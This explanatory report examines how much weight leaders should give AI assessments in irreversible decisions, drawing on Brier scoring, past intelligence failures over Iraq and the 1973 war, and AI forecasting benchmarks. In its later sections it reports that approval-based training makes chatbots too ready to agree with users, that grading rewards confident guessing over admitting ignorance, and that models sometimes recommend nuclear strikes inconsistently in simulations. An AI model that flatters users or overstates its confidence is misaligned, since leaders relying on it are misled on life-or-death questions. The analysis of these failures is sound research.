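# Calibrating leaders' trust in AI advice for irreversible, high-stakes decisions

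## Leaders, AI advice and decisions that cannot be undone

Heads of government, ministers, military commanders and executives have always acted on other people's judgments about matters they could not check themselves. Some of the judgments they rely on now come from artificial intelligence (AI). An AI assessment is a judgment about facts or the future that an AI model wholly or partly produces and someone intends to use in a decision. It may concern whether a neighbouring army will cross the border this month, or how a population would react to the fall of its ruler. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and generate answers in ordinary prose.

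The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give AI assessments. In everyday use, people who follow bad advice usually find out and adjust. A leader deciding whether to strike a target or evacuate a city may get only one attempt, on a question that nobody can settle beforehand. An adviser with an excellent average record can still be wrong on that occasion, and ignoring good advice can do as much harm as following bad advice.

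### Who asks, and for what

The case closest to an irreversible decision concerns Venezuela. Cortellessa reported in *What Trump Has Built* (2026), a profile for Time magazine, that President Donald Trump spent hours questioning Elon Musk's chatbot Grok during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. Goddard (2026) reproduces the passage in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to one official who was present, Grok described Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular, and predicted that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. The following month Trump ordered the mission that seized Maduro, and crowds celebrated. Officials told Time that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

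The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that there is no evidence that Grok's answer determined the operation. The article covers a demand by two senior Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, that the White House preserve its exchanges with chatbots as presidential records. One correct answer is weak evidence of Grok's reliability. Suppose Trump had thought it equally likely that Grok gets 90% of such questions right and that it gets 70% right. The correct answer should have raised his probability for the 90% figure from 50% to about 56% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)). The prediction was also fairly safe, since some people will celebrate the fall of almost any unpopular ruler.

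Other leaders describe more modest uses. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often turns to AI tools for a second opinion, asking what others have done and whether to think the complete opposite (Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea published an answer from Google's Gemini during a political dispute. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). The two uses can overlap, because whether a government goes ahead with an act may depend on whether it is lawful.

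AI also reaches leaders who never open a chatbot, because their staffs use it. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI the year before to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He added that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, a report's main conclusions (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and describes that first report as written by AI with no human involvement. In the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, credited AI tools with sifting data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react (DefenseScoop, 2026).

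Major General William Taylor, who led the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that he and his chatbot had become "really close lately". In US Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025), he describes using it to build models of how people make personal decisions that affect their organisation and its readiness. He also mentions AI that helps with prediction in intelligence work, but he does not describe asking the chatbot for battle orders.

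The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). By contrast, American policy keeps AI out of the nuclear launch decision, but AI is spreading through the sensing, warning and decision-support systems around it, as the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write in their foreword to Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues' *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners. A president who alone decides on a launch could therefore be responding to a warning that AI helped to produce.

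### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events an 80% chance and about 80 occur, the forecaster is calibrated at that level; if only 60 occur, the forecaster is overconfident. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the count will often be a few events above or below 80 by chance.

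Calibration by itself can be worthless. If five of 100 countries will have a coup next year, the base rate, meaning how often the event happens in comparable cases, is 5%. A forecaster who says "5%" for every country is perfectly calibrated but tells a foreign minister nothing about where to send help. This forecaster lacks resolution, which is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't. A colleague who says "50%" for ten countries, including the five that have coups, and "0%" for the other 90 is just as well calibrated and far more useful.

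A common measure of both qualities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the mean of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not, so one confident miss adds as much to the total as 81 confident hits. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

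Under this measure, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21. If the same forecaster says 95% to sound decisive, the expected score worsens to about 0.27.

For forecasts grouped by stated probability, the score splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)

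Here b is the base rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Resolution is the average squared gap between the observed frequencies and the base rate. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. The last term reflects how uncertain the questions were, and no forecaster can change it. In the coup example it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The forecaster who repeats the base rate has no calibration error and no resolution, and so scores 0.0475. The colleague also has no calibration error but has a resolution of 0.0225, and so scores 0.025.

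A score therefore means little unless we know which questions it came from. The useless coup forecaster's 0.0475 looks far better than the 0.16 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets on a run of 80% forecasts, but only because coups are rare. To compare forecasters fairly, we need their scores on the same questions, or at least the score that forecasting the base rate would have received on each set. Grok's reported answer about Venezuela can't be scored this way because it gave no probability and didn't specify how many people would have to celebrate for "many" to be true.

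### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards an adviser, whereas reliance is acting on the advice. The outcome depends on reliance, which does not always follow trust. A minister with ten minutes to decide and no other source may rely on a model she distrusts, and a general who admires a model may not read its output.

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) defines a person's trust level as the extent to which that person believes the AI's outputs to be correct or useful for the task. It defines trustworthiness as the degree to which the AI warrants trust, and trust calibration as the process of setting the trust level to match that trustworthiness. Calibrated trust in this sense is a property of the user, and can exist even when the model's own probabilities are wrong. If events that a model rates as 95% likely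 happen 80% of the time, a leader who knows this and reads "95%" as 80% trusts the model correctly.

Calibrated trust means relying on an adviser as far as its reliability on the kind of question at hand warrants. That reliability can vary between kinds of question. Suppose a model is right about shipping schedules 95% of the time and about a foreign ruler's intentions 60% of the time, while the ministry's own specialists are right 75% of the time on both. A minister who always follows the model over-relies on it for the ruler's intentions, while one who never follows it under-relies on it for shipping schedules. Trusting the model moderately on both questions gives it too little weight on shipping and too much on the ruler.

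Researchers call it automation bias when people follow a machine's advice, or fail to act because it gave no warning, despite other available evidence that this is wrong. They call it algorithm aversion when people reject a machine's advice even though following it would give better results. An institution can have both problems at once. Shanahan and Reiner warn that people who misjudge AI may treat it as a war-winning weapon in one domain while dismissing its relevance in another.

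Setting trust by the kind of question requires knowing where the model fails. Tomsett and colleagues illustrate this with an invented surveillance scene. An image classifier labels an enemy vehicle, and an accompanying explanation shows that the label is based on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that this enemy uses several patterns regardless of vehicle type, and so discounts the label in this case without dismissing the classifier altogether. The analyst can do this because they have independent knowledge and can see the reason for the output. A head of government reading a one-page brief often has neither the knowledge nor the explanation, and the brief's wording may encourage too much trust. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, cautions that AI assessments sound authoritative and that even analysts may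 give them too much weight.

### Irreversible decisions and unverifiable assessments

An irreversible decision is one whose main consequences nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or harm. The definition includes expense and harm because almost any policy can be formally reversed. A government can withdraw troops it sent across a border, but it cannot bring back the dead or restore its earlier relations with the neighbouring country. A leader who imposes a tariff because of a poor forecast can usually repeal it once data on its effects arrive.

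An assessment is unverifiable if nobody can find out whether it is true before the decision, and perhaps not afterwards either. This can happen in three ways.

Leaders may learn what they need to know too late to use it. They find out for certain whether a rival will retaliate against a strike only after the strike. They could answer some other questions by waiting, such as whether a warning of incoming missiles is genuine, but by then they may have lost the chance to respond.

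The action may also destroy the evidence of what would otherwise have happened. Suppose an assessment puts the chance of an enemy attack at 80%, the government strikes first, and no attack follows. The strike may have prevented an attack, or the enemy may never have planned one. The record looks the same in both cases, so leaders cannot use it to correct the adviser for a wrong assessment or give proper credit for a right one.

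There may also be too few comparable cases to judge by. As Shanahan and Reiner recall in their foreword, in 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to continue. There had been no earlier atomic explosions to count. Even a handful of cases is weak evidence, because an adviser who is right only 60% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting at least four of five questions right.

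Declining to act is not automatically safe. A government that waits for certainty about an epidemic can lose the weeks when it could have been contained, and a commander who dismisses a true warning cannot go back and heed it. Compton faced a similar choice. Stopping the work would have removed the risk to the atmosphere, but the Americans feared that Germany would build the bomb first. When both acting and waiting are irreversible, a leader who does nothing because of doubts about an assessment is betting that the assessment is wrong.

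### From the model to the decision

An assessment can change at several steps between the model and the final action. Tomsett and colleagues treat setting trust as a communication problem, and borrow political scientist Harold Lasswell's questions about who says what, in what form, to whom and with what effect. A hypothetical case shows why each part matters.

A defence ministry asks a model whether a neighbour will invade within 30 days. From the evidence it has, the model estimates a probability of 65%, which may or may not be reliable. An analyst then words this as "likely", which one reader may take to mean 55% and another 90%. As the judgement is reported upwards through a series of summaries, somebody cuts the note that a model produced it from three sources, two of them old. Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute was addressing this reporting stage when he said that AI brings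 new kinds of uncertainty that advisers must convey to the people making high-stakes decisions. The British government quoted him in *AI will be key to future national security decision making* (2024), its announcement of a study that two of its intelligence bodies had commissioned.

At the reception stage, the minister reads "likely", remembers that the last such brief proved right, and takes the word to mean "will". At the decision stage, the minister also has to consider how much harm a mobilisation or an invasion would do, and whether mobilising might provoke an invasion, none of which the 65% forecast covers. At the checking stage, somebody compares the forecast with the outcome to judge how much weight the next brief deserves. This requires a record of the original 65%. Even with that record, if the minister mobilised and the neighbour did not invade, it may be impossible to know whether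 the neighbour would have invaded otherwise.

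## How leaders were misled by human intelligence assessments

Leaders received badly flawed assessments from human advisers long before they had AI, and official inquiries have traced some of the failures in detail. In 2002 American and British intelligence agencies told their governments that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. This false alarm helped lead the two countries to invade in March 2003, and they found no significant stocks. Israeli military intelligence made the opposite error in October 1973. It told its government that an Egyptian attack was improbable, and Egypt and Syria attacked the next day.

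### Iraq's weapons, 2002–2003

In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could build a bomb by the end of the decade, as a presidential commission recounts in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report. In Britain the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials, agreed assessments for ministers and took responsibility for a dossier that Tony Blair's government published on 24 September 2002.

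According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the commission found that the estimate's claim that Iraq "has" biological weapons rested almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi refugee in Germany whom the Americans codenamed Curveball. Signs of trouble had emerged well before the estimate, and the Pentagon's human intelligence service had not even tried to validate his reporting, according to the commission's findings, reproduced by OnTheIssues (2005). Nobody had told Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, about the doubts when he repeated Curveball's story to the United Nations in February 2003.

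Britain's Secret Intelligence Service received Curveball's reports through a foreign agency and could not question him until after the war. It then learned that the reports had got an important technical detail wrong. The mobile laboratories he described would have made a slurry that did not keep well enough to stockpile. The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Committee of Privy Counsellors, 2004), usually called the Butler Review, concludes that his story, even if true, would not have supported the Joint Intelligence Committee's judgment that Iraq had recently made stocks of biological agent if it had been reported correctly.

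SIS had five main sources of its own, and two of them supplied about two-thirds of the reports it circulated in 2002. One passed on what his circle in Baghdad said about weapons stocks, and the other quoted a new informant whom SIS came to doubt seriously. SIS withdrew all the reports from a third source. After the war it still considered the remaining two reliable, and their reports had been less worrying than the rest. The Butler committee thought the reporting was bad partly because SIS had asked proven agents about matters well outside their usual territory. SIS had in effect judged them by their record on a different kind of question.

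Caveats disappeared as the reports moved upwards. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) described the intelligence on mobile laboratories as uncorroborated. In September an informant told the Secret Intelligence Service about mobile fermentation equipment, supposedly for making protein for food and animal feed. He was suspicious of its purpose but did not connect it with biological warfare. On 9 September the JIC wrote that such equipment "could produce" biological agent. Two weeks later, the British government's dossier stated that recent intelligence "confirms" that the Iraqi military had developed mobile facilities, and Blair told Parliament the same day that Iraq now had mobile biological weapons facilities.

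Senator Pat Roberts, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called a similar fault in the American estimate "layering". A judgment loses its qualifications, and the next analyst builds on it as if it were a fact (*Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence*, 2004). His committee also found that the agencies had not adequately explained the uncertainties to policymakers (OnTheIssues, 2004). In Britain, the JIC sometimes chose worst-case estimates for good reasons, such as protecting troops, and usually labelled them as such. Later papers tended to repeat the estimates without the label. Officials could then treat Iraq's failure to account for weapons on the scale of the worst case as further evidence of deceit.

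In Britain, however, the warnings were lost mostly at the very end, when they were left out of the dossier. The Butler committee found that JIC papers generally reported the underlying intelligence correctly, and that ministers would have seen the warnings in them. Yet Blair wrote in the dossier's foreword that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry found in 2016 that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt. Better wording from analysts gives limited protection against a leader who reads the caveats and remains certain. After the Butler Review, the JIC began describing the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence in a box on the front page of each assessment, as its former chairman Sir John Scarlett told the Inquiry in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September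 2002*.

Hardly anyone tested the assumption behind these assessments, that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The Senate committee called it a "collective presumption" (CNN, 2004). The Iraq Inquiry traced the British version back to 1991 and found that neither the JIC nor policymakers ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons or programmes. Officials took Iraq's denials as part of a strategy of deception and, when United Nations inspectors returned and found little, put this down to Iraqi concealment. The inspectors reported better Iraqi cooperation on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, and the inquiry concluded that this report should certainly have prompted a review.

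### Israel and the Yom Kippur War

Israeli intelligence officers assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and hold off the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They called this central assumption "the Concept". Unlike Curveball's story, the Concept was initially based on good evidence. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, had passed Israel authentic documents about Egypt's thinking. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had, and the analysts kept relying on the Concept after it no longer described Egypt's thinking.

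A correct forecast then reinforced the error. When Egypt appeared to prepare for war in the spring of 1973, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered costly precautions. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, rated war improbable, and no war came. His confidence and reputation grew.

In early October Egyptian forces massed by the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise, Syria reinforced its front, and the Soviet Union began flying out its advisers' families. Zeira's analysts explained most of these signs as innocent. On 5 October they described Egyptian deployments that looked like preparations for an attack, but they still rated the probability that Egypt meant to fight as "low". That night Marwan warned the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would start the next day. The government ordered a large mobilisation on the morning of 6 October, and the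 attack came at about two that afternoon. Israel avoided defeat, but about 2,600 of its soldiers died in the war.

A commission under Shimon Agranat, president of the Supreme Court, published its first findings in April 1974. It blamed the analysts' stubborn attachment to the Concept and Zeira's assurance that he could give the army enough warning to call up its reserves, which the army had relied on in planning its defence. It also criticised the fact that military intelligence was in practice the cabinet's only source of national assessments. In the first days of October, a junior officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, had written that the exercise might be cover for war, but his superiors had not passed this on. The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and several other officers. It did not hold the prime minister, Golda Meir, or the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, responsible, which angered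 many Israelis, and Meir resigned within days. Military intelligence later appointed devil's advocates to argue against its own assessments.

### Are such failures inevitable?

In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He observed that in the best-known failures, somebody usually had the relevant information, but the leaders who received it misread or discounted it. Evidence about an enemy's plans is ambiguous, so people fall back on what they already believe. Betts also argued that each remedy has a drawback. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms and leaders stop listening. If an agency presents several competing views, a leader can pick the one that suits existing policy. He concluded that reform could reduce the number of failures slightly, and that governments should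 make plans that can survive some failures.

The Iraqi case supports Betts's point about remedies. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been closer to a nuclear weapon than Western agencies had thought. The Butler committee found that past underestimates like this had a more lasting effect on British analysts than past overestimates did. The analysts had learned to avoid missing a threat, which made a false alarm more likely. But Betts's argument shows only that the failure rate cannot be zero. A leader would want to treat assessments very differently if one in five were wrong than if one in 500 were.

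Robert Jervis, another political scientist, studied the Iraq failure at the CIA's request. He argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. Iraq had built chemical weapons, used them and lied to inspectors. It seemed far-fetched that Saddam Hussein had got rid of them and still behaved as though he had something to hide. Even Hans Blix, who led the inspections, later wrote that his private gut feeling had been that Iraq still had prohibited items.

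Suppose an analyst in late 2002 thought it 90% likely that Iraq had the weapons, and that inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding them if they existed. After a fruitless search, the probability should fall to about 82% (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10)), which is still far from concluding that Iraq had nothing. It would be a mistake for the analyst to assume that Iraq would successfully hide everything, because the estimate would then stay at 90% however long the inspectors searched.

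More doubt about the intelligence might not have stopped the war. The Butler committee found that no new intelligence lay behind the British government's decision in early 2002 that it needed to take stronger action against Iraq. Blair told the committee that tolerance of Iraq's programmes had changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but their pace had not. However, Chilcot criticised the government for presenting the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", according to The Irish Times' *Chilcot report*. Ministers and members of Parliament might have given the inspectors more time if they had heard "probably".

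### How often intelligence forecasts are right

Inquiries investigate disasters, so a reader who knows intelligence only through them will think intelligence less reliable than it is. When Lord Butler presented his report, he said that successes in preventing attacks are frequent but nobody hears about them (his statement appears in Acronym's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws' in the UK's Iraq* (2004)). Estimating how often analysts are right requires scoring all their forecasts, including the routine ones.

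*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) measured the accuracy of forecasts from a Canadian government unit whose 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa. Between 2005 and 2011, the analysts gave their forecasts a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10 in internal drafts, but left these numbers out of the finished reports. Two outside experts then determined what had happened. From 3,881 judgments, Mandel and Barnes kept 1,514 that were unconditional forecasts with a number and a clear outcome.

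The analysts did very well. In 94% of cases they had put the probability on the correct side of 50%. Their mean Brier score was 0.074, whereas always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240. In terms of the formula given earlier:

0.074 = 0.016 (calibration error) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.240 (uncertainty of the questions)

The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was greater on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. The remaining 6% of forecasts, about 90, were on the wrong side of 50%, which is enough to compile a long list of intelligence failures from a mostly accurate record.

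Mandel and Barnes checked whether their results depended on leaving out forecasts that were hard to score. About 20% of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, often because the analyst had worded them too vaguely. Including these forecasts with partial or middling outcomes worsened the Brier score only to 0.090. In a separate check, they added forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might", treating each as a 50% probability, and the score was 0.097.

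Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had earlier found political experts to be poor and overconfident forecasters, was more cautious about what the result means. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) note that 96% of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while many of those in Tetlock's earlier study looked five years ahead or more. More than half of the Canadian forecasts earned a nearly perfect score, which suggests that many were easy. Experts rated the forecasts' difficulty only afterwards, when hindsight could affect their ratings. Tetlock and Mellers also remark that an analyst whose only miss was World War III would get little credit, yet the Brier score treats a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad.

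Mandel and Barnes partly answered the point about easy questions in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They scored 2,013 forecasts and found that the analysts were as accurate in their reports' key judgments as elsewhere. That is reassuring about routine work, but the forecasts still come from one country's analysts and concern future events, whereas the central question about Iraq was whether hidden weapons already existed. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, so other governments cannot easily tell whether their own analysts do as well.

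### How leaders shape what they hear

A leader can influence an assessment without dictating it. Before the Iraq war, the Joint Intelligence Committee made Iraq's weapons a first-order priority for collecting intelligence and Iraqi politics a third-order one, so Britain learned little about how Saddam's government worked. On 5 September 2002, the prime minister's office asked the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) whether it had anything more for the government's dossier on Iraq's weapons. Six days later, SIS issued a report from "a new source on trial" about the production of chemical and biological agents, which reassured the dossier's drafters that production was under way.

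Experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff, including Brian Jones, the head of its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons branch, thought parts of the dossier were too certain. Their superiors overruled them by relying on the new report, which SIS had restricted so tightly that the experts could not see it. SIS withdrew the report in July 2003. Neither British inquiry found that politicians had improperly changed the dossier's text. Politicians did not need to change it, because officials already knew what the government hoped to find and were under pressure to supply it. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats on the Senate committee disagreed about whether anyone had pressed analysts to reach particular conclusions.

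In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, weeks after the council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. That judgement contradicted President Trump's grounds for deporting Venezuelans. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes a wider campaign of firings and revoked security clearances, and argues that it is teaching American intelligence officers to keep quiet. If so, the president loses information even when analysts agree with him, because he cannot tell whether they believe what they say or are afraid to disagree.

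### Which faults an AI adviser could share

An AI model would have been no better able than the JIC to discover that Curveball's reports were wrong. It would have had the same text, including the technical error, and could not have gone to Germany to question him. Its output might also have reflected the general presumption that Iraq had the weapons, since most of what officials and commentators wrote about Iraq before 2003 assumed this. If several agencies had consulted the same model, their agreement would have looked like corroboration. A model can also drop a caveat as easily as an official can when it summarises other summaries.

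Political pressure would affect an AI model differently from a human analyst, because the model has no job or security clearance to lose. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval of their answers, which can make the chatbots too ready to agree with the user. A leader can also reword a question until the answer is welcome, and the official who chooses or configures the model may want to please the leader.

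Some of the other faults look easier for an AI to avoid. A model with access to the original reports could check each use of "confirms" in a draft against what the informant said. In minutes, it could set out the case that Iraq had no weapons, without an analyst risking their reputation. It could also give that case a probability that someone could later score. Officials could have the model reassess the evidence from scratch after every inspection report, but they would have to want a reassessment. In early 2003, no minister asked the JIC to reconsider its judgment of the previous September, and the JIC did not suggest it.

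## How accurate AI models' forecasts and crisis advice are

An AI model will give a probability for almost any question, including whether a country has hidden weapons. Readers can't tell from the figure alone whether it rests on a good weighing of the evidence or on very little. The best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as expert human forecasters on public questions about the coming weeks and months. Researchers know much less about AI advice in a crisis, which they have tested only in simulations. In those simulations, models often change their answers when someone rewords or repeats the question.

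### Three ways to get a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. An analyst can therefore ask whether a neighbouring country will invade within 30 days, request a one-word answer, and read off the probability of "yes". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises earlier research in which larger models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

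These internal probabilities apply to words, so they are harder to interpret as forecasts outside such simple formats. In a written brief, the model can express the same judgment as "an invasion is likely" or "they will probably attack". It divides its probability among the possible wordings, so a low figure for one sentence is weak evidence about the event. If the model first writes three paragraphs that argue for an invasion, the final "yes" may get 99% because it fits the preceding text. Many commercial chatbots do not show users these probabilities.

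A user can ask any chatbot to state a probability. Metaculus, a website for forecasting competitions, tells its own test models to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes and how each outcome could come about before giving a percentage. But the model generates that percentage as text, so it need not match the model's internal probabilities. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right.

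The analyst can also ask the same question 20 times and count the answers, which can differ because models usually choose each token partly at random. If 15 of 20 runs predict an invasion, the analyst might report a 75% probability. But this percentage measures how consistent the model is, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If the evidence supports a 60% probability of invasion and the model always names the likelier outcome, all 20 runs will predict an invasion and the count will give 100%. The operator can also change how often the runs agree by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

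Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 9,514 multiple-choice prompts about nuclear policy and ran each prompt five times. On prompts about escalating a crisis, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. On 24% of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A leader who asks only once cannot see this disagreement.

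### How training rewards confident guessing

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this training naturally leads to some hallucinations, which are plausible false statements, because a model that cannot tell certain falsehoods from facts will produce both.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing right averages 0.2 points by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Developers compete on these tests, so they favour models that guess. If a test instead deducted three points for a wrong answer, a model with probability p of being right would average p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points by guessing,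 which is better than the zero for "I don't know" only if p is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the popular tests, since adding a few hallucination tests would leave the old incentive in place.

An intelligence service could create the same incentive if it chooses a model only by how often its yes-or-no answers are right. It may then pick a model that never indicates when the evidence is inadequate. The Brier score avoids this problem because it rewards honest probabilities.

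Later training can make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Developers commonly ask people to compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. People often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out, so a model can get more reward for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam before this training, and less closely afterwards. This effect is not inevitable, since developers can also train a model on forecasts and reward it for a good Brier score.

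### Forecasting contests against people

ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters, tests AI models against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, describes two types of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concern one-off events. One asked whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Each round has 250 questions of each type, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026),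 a pseudonymous analysis of the test's data.

A test like this must keep the model from seeing the answers. The model may have learned the outcome of a past event in training, or it may find a later article that mentions the outcome when it searches the web. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such studies, notes that the developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. They also tried the system on 64 live questions, which they considered too few to distinguish it from the market. ForecastBench avoids leaks by using only questions whose answers nobody knows when forecasts are submitted.

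Expert forecasters clearly beat every model in the first ForecastBench comparison in 2024. By October 2025, GPT-4.5 trailed superforecasters with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute later reported that the best model trailed superforecasters by 0.017 and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a wide margin of error (*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*).

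In July 2026, sooner than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. Comparing it with the superforecasters, the institute calculated a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The test found no significant difference, but either the system or the superforecasters could still be more accurate.

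The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, so the organisers adjust each score for difficulty. On market questions they do this by comparing the forecast's error with that of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Forecasters on both sides could see an older price, from ten days before. Dominus gives results for August 2026 on the test's own index, which convert to these Brier scores:

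| Forecaster, on market questions | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 0.055 |
| Superforecasters (forecasts from 2024) | 0.060 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 0.077 |
| Market price ten days earlier | 0.085 |
| ForecastBench's own basic models, shown the earlier price | 0.102 |
| The same models, not shown any price | 0.235 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |

The basic models did hardly better than a coin toss without the market price, and when given the price they did worse than if they had copied it. Dominus estimates that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than copying. This matters because a president may have no market to consult on a secret matter, such as whether a rival's mobilisation is a bluff. But the basic models also lacked the leading entries' search tools, so Cassi's system might lose much less accuracy without a price.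 About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which makes them easier than most questions that reach a head of government.

The comparison's data on human forecasters is weak. Thirty-nine superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have since had an outcome, while some AI systems have answered thousands. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself had acknowledged that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

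Metaculus avoids this difficulty by giving AI bots and professional forecasters the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots, 62 of them Metaculus's own, competed in a 297-question tournament, and ten professionals answered 99 of those questions. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. They then compared the combined forecasts of all ten professionals with those of the ten best bots, which they had chosen by their results on the other questions.

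The bots' team scored −1.25, up from −20.03 a year earlier. Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question where the professionals said 80% and the event occurred, the bots would score roughly −20 for saying 65% and −1.25 for saying 79%. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions in spring 2026, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots did relatively well at predicting numbers and worse at yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that there were few questions of each type.

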